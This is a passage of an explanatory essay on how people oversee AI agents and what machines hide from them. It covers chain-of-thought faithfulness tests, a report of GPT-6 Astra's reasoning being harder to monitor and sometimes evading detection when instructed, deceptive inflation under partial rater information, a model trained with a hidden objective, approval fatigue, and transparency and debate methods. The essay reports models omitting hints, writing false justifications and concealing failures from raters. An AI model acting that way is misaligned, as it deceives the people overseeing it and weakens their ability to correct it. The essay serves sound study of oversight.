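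| 3. The agent reads the error log | 3,000 lines with two kinds of error | "Read the error log" |
| 4. It looks up the provider's instructions | A web page from 2023 | "Searched the web" |
| 5. It asks to change a setting | The old value and the reasons for the change | The command and a button to approve it |
| 6. A second agent tests the change | "12 tests passed, 2 skipped: no access to live payments" | "Tests passed" |
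| 7. The model reports back | Everything above | "Fixed. The provider's address had changed." |

The context contained good reasons to doubt the final report. The log had a second kind of error, the web page was three years old, and nobody had tried the change on a live payment. The owner had to approve the change at step 5 without knowing any of this.

The owner may also have had a fact that the agent lacked, such as the shop's switch to another provider in June. They could then have corrected the note from March, but they didn't know it existed. Hidden context can therefore stop people from supplying missing context, because they can't see what needs correcting.

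Displaying everything would not solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a person overseeing an agent has to follow: its reasoning, its choice of tools, what it sends to them, its plans, its exchanges with other parts of the system, and all its output. An agent generates this material faster than people can read it, and some of it changes or disappears as the agent works. Models also sometimes misreport what a tool returned, so the owner couldn't be sure that the 12 tests had passed.

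People cope by taking shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee programming agents. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so their habits may not be typical. But the developers used agents heavily and knew the agents' weaknesses, so a shop owner would probably find overseeing them harder.

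### Testing whether the reasoning mentions what mattered

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If it is faithful to what produced the answer, a reader can learn from it which parts of the context mattered. The usual test of this relies on a hint:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
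3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The score is the share of answers switched to the hinted option for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 answers out of 1,000 switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a careful tester measures how many switches would have happened by chance.

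Turpin and colleagues published early results of this kind in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. Models then favoured A on new questions and justified their choice with arguments that did not mention the pattern.

Reasoning models also left out hints they had used. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian article on this research, reports that the team also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, and that the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* quotes Anthropic's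 conclusion that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". "Hide" is a stronger claim than the percentages support, because they measure how often models mentioned the hints but not why they left them out.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test by Young of 12 models that anyone can download, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The same paper cites evidence that one common training method, which rewards a model only for correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint.

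Some of the variation comes from scoring. If the chain of thought says only that "C is the standard view", researchers must decide whether this counts as mentioning the professor. They usually use a program to decide, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how much the score depends on which program they choose. The reasoning and the final answer can also differ in whether they mention a hint, which is the subject of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). A user who sees only the answer may therefore learn less than these scores suggest.

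The stated reasons may be true even when the score is low. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, according to Exame. The professor's remark might lead a model to consider C first, find a sound argument for it and choose it for that reason. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. But these explanations still omit the professor, so users can't learn from them that the model used the remark.

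Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the chain of thought short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, as *Lie to Me* explains. If they break a crucial step and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

### Less revealing reasoning in newer models

Developers also use the chain of thought to catch agents that break rules. Here they care about monitorability, which OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines by how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour the reasoning contains. Reasoning can be useful for this even if it omits many harmless influences.

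On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decrease isn't simply a result of Astra writing less.

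OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning could also have reduced the number of flags.

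A monitor sometimes does worse when it reads a model's reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review simulated records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame reports that the reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation for the model does not explain the increase or give the number of records. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The reasoning may also have contained a plausible excuse for each action, much as highlighting praise in a film review can make a wrong label more convincing.

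Test results may also not carry over to ordinary use. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions it analysed. A model that treats the two situations differently could reason more openly in one of them.

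### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals about difficult tasks. A model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the opinion down. An agent that has to combine facts from dozens of files may need to record intermediate results in some form in its chain of thought. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defended the value of such reasoning in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

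OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this view, reporting that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The British result doesn't contradict this, since reasoning may reveal a problem in one setting and make it seem justified in another.

But the argument applies to fewer tasks as models improve. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, which found that newer models could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to architecture, training methods and attempts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. OpenAI had earlier found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small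 model is easier to check but uses more computing power per answer, so a company serving millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger model.

Changes in architecture could make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' worries about looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of a model's internal processing before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

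Even with today's models, the argument gives little help to someone like the shop owner. They want to know whether the agent relied on an old web page or a note in its memory. A model can use either one as easily as it can use the professor's remark, so it may have no need to write about it. (Tracing an answer to its sources and reading the model's internal representations are attempts to find out without relying on the model's own account.)

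### Raters who see only part of the work

Training can also teach a model to leave people with the wrong impression. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a program learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the model to produce outputs that the program predicts people will prefer. Earlier theory assumed that the raters saw everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when they don't. For instance, ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model used.

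Let J be the true average value of what an assistant does, and J_obs its average value as judged by a rater who sees only part of it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the value, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Standard training maximizes J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the result can be worse than the best possible behaviour:

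- Deceptive inflation makes results look better than they are. Both E⁺ and J_obs are higher than under the best behaviour.
- Overjustification pays a cost to impress the rater. E⁻ is lower than under the best behaviour, but so is J.

They prove that if training selects a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is really worse, at least one of these failures has occurred. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. J_obs has gone up while J has gone down, so by the formula E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever the rater preferred.

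In the main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant has already installed one program, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install a second program, which works half the time. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. If the assistant tries with error messages switched off, a failure brings the total to −5, one point lower because the user would rather know about it, but the log looks as though the assistant had stopped after the first program.

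Suppose a rater who sees such a log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have failed without a message. The rater then values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first program | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second with error messages off | 3 | 4.5 |

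Training selects the last option, although it is actually worth less than trying with error messages on. The rater overestimates its value by 1.5 points, so this is deceptive inflation. Training would favour leaving the messages on only if the rater were more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure.

A rater who is too suspicious can cause overjustification. Suppose the second program leaves nothing in the log when it installs correctly, and the rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. Training may then favour a setting that fills the log with proof of the installation, even though the rater dislikes long logs and would have been better off with a silent, successful installation. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

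These errors would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved. A rater who knew that the assistant always tried the second program with error messages off would recognize the bare log as a failure. Since raters rarely know this, Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for what a rater believes on seeing each log. They ran four trials with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four, while the corrected version led to the right one in three, though they attributed one of the three to luck.

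The corrected version failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the rater's choices can be used to estimate only an average value for the two kinds of success. A program could infer that success with the messages off is very valuable, and no feedback on the logs would contradict it.

Lang and colleagues prove that, where no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the values the program infers. Real raters would be much harder to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody forms an opinion about every file on a computer. The researchers suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. They also point to work by Mallen and Belrose (2024) on combining cheap ratings based on partial information with expensive ones based on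 everything that happened.

The examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that these failures can happen but not how often they do. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had partial information or limited time.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The rater could avoid these mistakes by asking the assistant what happened, if the answer were reliable. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model's internal calculations contain, whether or not it appears in the output. The problem is how to get a model to report this information rather than what a person would conclude from the visible evidence.

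Suppose developers train the installation assistant to answer the question "Did the second program install?" The resulting model might answer from its information about the computer, or it might predict what the rater will conclude from the log. Both kinds of model give the same answer when the log gives the rater the right impression, so ratings can't distinguish them in those cases. But if the log misleads the rater, the model that predicts the rater's conclusion gets the better rating.

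Developers could include cases where the rater has checked the computer and knows the truth. This would penalize a model that predicts what people conclude from the log, but not one that predicts what they conclude after the most thorough check they can make. The second model would still give a wrong answer whenever a thorough check was misleading, and the person would have no way to notice.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They added that developers would have to translate a model's internal categories into human ones, and the two may not match. For example, a model that predicts race from an X-ray uses a pattern that radiologists have no name for. Hint tests avoid most of this difficulty because the researchers planted the hint and know what an honest account should mention. The shop owner has no known input like this to check the agent's report against.

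### How much of an agent's work people review

Many safety rules assume that a person will catch what the agent does not report. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at this because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can review, and it repeatedly asks for permission. The user gets used to approving, loses track of the work and, over time, loses the skill to judge it. If developers then train on those approvals, they may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The user would then be in the same position as Lang's rater, even if the missing information was available all along.

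Mitchell and colleagues present the last step as a risk and give no example of a product that has gone through the whole cycle. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorize as they happen.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests, but that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe.

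In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed.

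Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own, which may have made them less careful. Working on someone else's project doesn't easily explain why they refused fewer commands later in a session, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. The experiment supports the claim that repeated approval wears down attention, but it didn't measure lasting loss of skill.

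Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users may change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, rather than stop supervising them. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is a good use of information that only the user had.

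The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it appears. People who have turned off approvals can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so they would probably interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention than before. In addition, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

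The same study looked at agents that other companies had built with Anthropic's models. In 73% of the actions it sampled, a person appeared to be involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and a person counted as involved may not have looked at the specific action.

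In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. The user then has to take over after a period with little reason to follow the work, much like Bainbridge's plant operator.

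People seem to look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of these users must have preferred a different approach rather than found a mistake, but the rejections suggest that people were reading the plans. But Mitchell and colleagues note that some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In the shop example, the owner could have read every line of the plan at step 2 and still not known that the second agent had skipped two tests at step 6.

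## Ways to show people what the machine used

Researchers have tried to reveal omissions like the shop agent's skipped tests by redesigning displays, attaching sources to answers, tracing answers to the text that influenced them, reading models' internal activity, and having models argue before a judge.

### Displays built on situation awareness

In 2014 the US Army Research Laboratory published a guide to what a machine should show the person supervising it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Endsley's three levels of awareness and set out what an agent would have to display to support each one. Their agents were robots and planning software, but a navigation app can serve as an example:

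- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The app shows that it will leave the motorway at the next exit.
- Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered. The app shows that phones further along the motorway have stopped moving, and that it is treating the side road as open.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. The app shows a saving of 12 minutes, with low confidence because few phones are on the side road.

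Level 2 gives the driver information that only the machine has, the speeds of the other phones. It also helps the driver use information the machine lacks. A driver who passed a sign about flooding can see that the app is treating the road as open, and can correct it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) makes the same point about military planners. If an agent shows that it planned around three constraints, an officer with a recent intelligence report can tell it to ignore one of them.

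Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can skip one, since someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues also did not expect such displays to make people trust agents more, because trust should fall if a display shows that an agent is unreliable.

In the best-known test, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants manage several unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended a first and a second plan for each of 24 missions. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5%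 of the time.

Participants were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload. Stowers and colleagues replicated the experiment and again found the best performance with the fullest display, but people took longer to decide. Both experiments used college students.

Better overall performance can hide a weakness in catching errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students did a similar task, in which the software recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from leaving out something that affected a vehicle, such as rain on its route, or from miscalculating the effect. The fuller display showed which factors the software had counted and how much each had changed its scores. If the software had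 left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's chart.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These rates imply that the students chose the right vehicle in about 82.5% of missions with the basic display and 86.5% with the fuller one. Almost all of the gain came from accepting good advice more often. The students caught hardly any more of the software's mistakes with the fuller display, even though it contained direct evidence of them. One likely reason is that they had to notice that a symbol was missing. They had averaged about 83% in practice missions without advice, so the software may have helped little with the basic display, but the comparison is rough because the practice came first.

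Tatasciore and colleagues also told half the students, mission by mission, whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. This had no overall effect on accuracy. Students rejected 74% of wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident, so losses on some missions cancelled out gains on others.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time with a transparent display and 51.3% without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that the display protected them. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with more information checked the automation less and decided faster, without becoming more accurate. People can evidently accept an orderly account of the machine's reasons instead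 of checking them. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* found that a fuller display improved accuracy but did not make up for cutting the time per decision from 25 seconds to 12.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable trend:

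- Accuracy improved in several studies where people judged an agent's proposals. There was less sign of benefit where people only monitored an agent.
- Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found no effect.
- Only two studies found that workload rose. The others that reported results found no change or a reduction.
- Response times became shorter in some studies, longer in another and stayed the same in a third group.

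Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, and the smallest had ten participants. A count of favourable results also doesn't show how large the average benefit is. When Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

Studies with experts suggest that where the information appears matters. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose experiments van de Merwe and colleagues describe, tested licensed nuclear operators. When the display showed what the automation was doing next to the relevant pump or valve, operators responded faster to faults and found the work less complex. A separate set of screens showing the activities of an agent running the whole plant did not improve awareness, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant itself, perhaps because they were watching the agent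 instead. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators displays that included the inputs to a collision-avoidance system. The navigators' awareness improved and their workload did not rise.

These displays can reveal inputs that a designer would otherwise have withheld, and can better summarize inputs that the machine has compressed. Designers can build them only if they can list the agent's reasons. That was easy for software that compared fuel, time and visibility, but nobody can write an accurate level 2 display for a model that infers race from the texture of an X-ray. *Deciphering automation transparency* also raises the question of whether people would do better with the extra information and no recommendation. They would then have to form their own view, but they would lose advice that is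 usually right.

### Sources, dates and databases not searched

A display can also show where each claim came from, information that readers of the report on the Chinese ship lacked. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* proposes a shared store of information that would let anyone in an organization trace a decision back to the data behind it.

In one test, showing people the age of a piece of information did harm. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. Some saw only that the agent recommended a new route. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

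When people had little other information about the route, the reason made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. People who also saw the age did about as badly as those given no reason, and both groups trusted the agent more than those given the reason alone did. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the reasons gave no general benefit, and people who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them.

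People probably had trouble with "1 hour" because they could not tell what it implied. Fog may clear in an hour or get thicker. A date helps only a reader who knows how quickly that kind of information becomes unreliable, so a better display might also show how often reports of that age turn out to be wrong. Similarly, in the target database that listed the school at Minab, a warning that an entry is old would be more useful if it included the share of similar entries that had changed.

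Links let people check a source, but people rarely click them in everyday searches. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches must have been trivial, and an intelligence analyst has stronger reasons to check sources.

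Links to sources can still affect people's decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This is some of the better evidence for showing people sources, though the study used questions whose answers people could look up.

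The sources also have to support the claims. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and found that only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those products are now old, but even a citation that supports a claim can misrepresent where the model got it. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a page that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

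A system can also list the databases it did not search. This is easy, because software can record its own queries. At Minab, a line saying that nobody had searched the analysts' separate tool would have given a reviewer somewhere to look for the note from 2019. But the number of unsearched databases is practically unlimited, so somebody has to decide which are relevant enough to list. If every target came with the same list of 20 databases, reviewers would soon stop reading it. Secrecy is another problem, since an agency may be unable to show a source to everyone who acts on the information.

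Provenance works best for withheld inputs. It can also undo some compression by letting a reader open the items behind a summary. It cannot help with a pattern that no person can perceive, and on its own it does not show which of several sources changed the answer.

### Tracing an answer to the text that influenced it

To find out which sources mattered, a program can remove parts of a model's context and measure what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed a practical version of this in *ContextCite*. It has four steps:

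1. The program divides the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. It makes a few dozen altered copies of the context, each with about half the passages removed at random.
3. For each copy, it calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answer. The model doesn't have to write a new one.
4. It fits a simple model that predicts this likelihood from which passages were present.

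If p is the probability of the original answer, the simple model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the first passage is present and 0 if not, and w₁ is its estimated influence. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter. This is why about 32 altered copies can be enough for a context with many more passages.

Suppose the shop owner's agent would write "The provider's address had changed" with 90% probability whenever the old web page was in its context, and 10% otherwise. The log-odds are 2.2 with the page and −2.2 without it, so the page gets a weight of 4.4 and everything else gets zero. The owner could then learn that the answer depended on a page from 2023, even if the agent never mentioned it. The same method could expose a professor's remark in a hint test.

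If the note from March also contained the address, either source would be enough to produce the answer. Removing one source at a time would not change the answer, so both would look irrelevant. ContextCite removes passages at random, so both would be missing from about a quarter of the copies, and each would get a weight of about 2.2. These weights would identify both sources, but they wouldn't show that either one alone could be removed without changing the answer. Feature attribution has a similar weakness when inputs interact.

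Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's accuracy in two ways. They removed the passages with the highest weights and measured how far the probability of the answer fell, and they compared the predicted and actual effects of removing new combinations of passages. ContextCite did better than methods based on the model's attention or on how similar each passage was to the answer. Both tests measure the model's behaviour, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion about which passage should have mattered.

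The main cost is computing power, because the model has to process dozens of versions of the context for one answer. Later work has reduced this:

- *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses shortcuts, such as smaller stand-in models, to estimate the effect of removing each passage more than 300 times faster.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removal experiments to learn which parts of a model's attention indicate real influence. It can then estimate influence without further removals, with accuracy that the paper reports as comparable to using many of them.
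- *SelfCite* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to cite its sources, rewarding citations whose removal makes the answer less likely and which are enough to support the answer on their own. This raised a standard citation score by up to 5.3 points.

This method is harder to apply to agents. The web page might have shaped the agent's plan, which might then have shaped its final report. If a program removes the web page but leaves the plan in place, the report may hardly change, and the program will attribute the report to the plan. Someone would then have to trace what shaped the plan, and errors could build up over a long task. The method also cannot identify what a model learned in training, or a fact that was never in the context, such as the shop's switch to another provider in June.

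### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text as lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from these numbers. For example, a probe might predict whether the model has represented a web page as out of date.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it. The same uncertainty arose with diagnostic X-ray models that encode race. Researchers test whether a model uses the information by altering the pattern that encodes it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

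In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each active element in the stand-in tends to represent one recognizable idea, and the researchers traced how these elements influenced one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step.

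In another of their examples, a user asked for help with a calculation too hard for the model and mentioned having got 4 as the answer. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Someone who read only the written steps would have taken them for an independent check.

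These readings are still partial. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the stand-in could differ from the real model. An expert needed hours to interpret the result even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the shop owner's agent had read something much longer, a log of 3,000 lines.

Researchers can test the wider usefulness of such tools by checking whether investigators can find an aim that was deliberately hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Because the successful teams also searched the training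 data, the result is stronger evidence for giving investigators wide access than for relying on internal readings alone.

In ordinary use, researchers have no planted secret to check their reading of a model's internal activity against, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge remains. Still, reading internal activity is the only approach in this section that could in principle identify an input people cannot perceive, though someone would have to put the pattern into human terms. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give customers.

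### Debate before a judge who cannot read the source

Someone who can't read everything a machine has read could instead listen to two machines debate it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each model defends a different answer, and a judge picks the winner. If one debater leaves out an important fact, the other has a reason to mention it.

Researchers test the idea by giving two debaters a story and hiding it from the judge, who sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software confirms that the quotations are real. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who may be defending the wrong answer.

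Parrish and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that short exchanges of arguments did not make judges more accurate. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges, and the judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

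Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a passage that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information. Debate therefore seems to help mainly by getting the relevant passages to the judge.

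Later work has moved beyond hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. In theory, a dishonest debater in a long argument can still divide a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest one knows there is a mistake but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a form of debate avoids this under certain assumptions, but their proof is about idealized debaters.

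Debate can reveal inputs that a single model would have withheld or left out of a summary, provided that both debaters have them and can quote them. A second model with the shop agent's full context could have pointed out the two skipped tests. It could not have mentioned the new payment provider, because neither model had that information. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same things. The judge has to spend time on an argument for every decision, so debate suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine approvals.

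### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of what a machine used, but more about kinds of input than about the inputs to a particular case. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, must make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it. Neither article gives the overseer an explicit right to see the values behind one output. Article 12 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, which must log the database they searched and the input that produced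 a match.

Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". A rejected loan applicant might argue that a wrong income figure was a main element. But the article does not mention inputs, so courts will have to decide how much detail it requires.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification and will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes,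 so these duties would not have applied to the target database at Minab.
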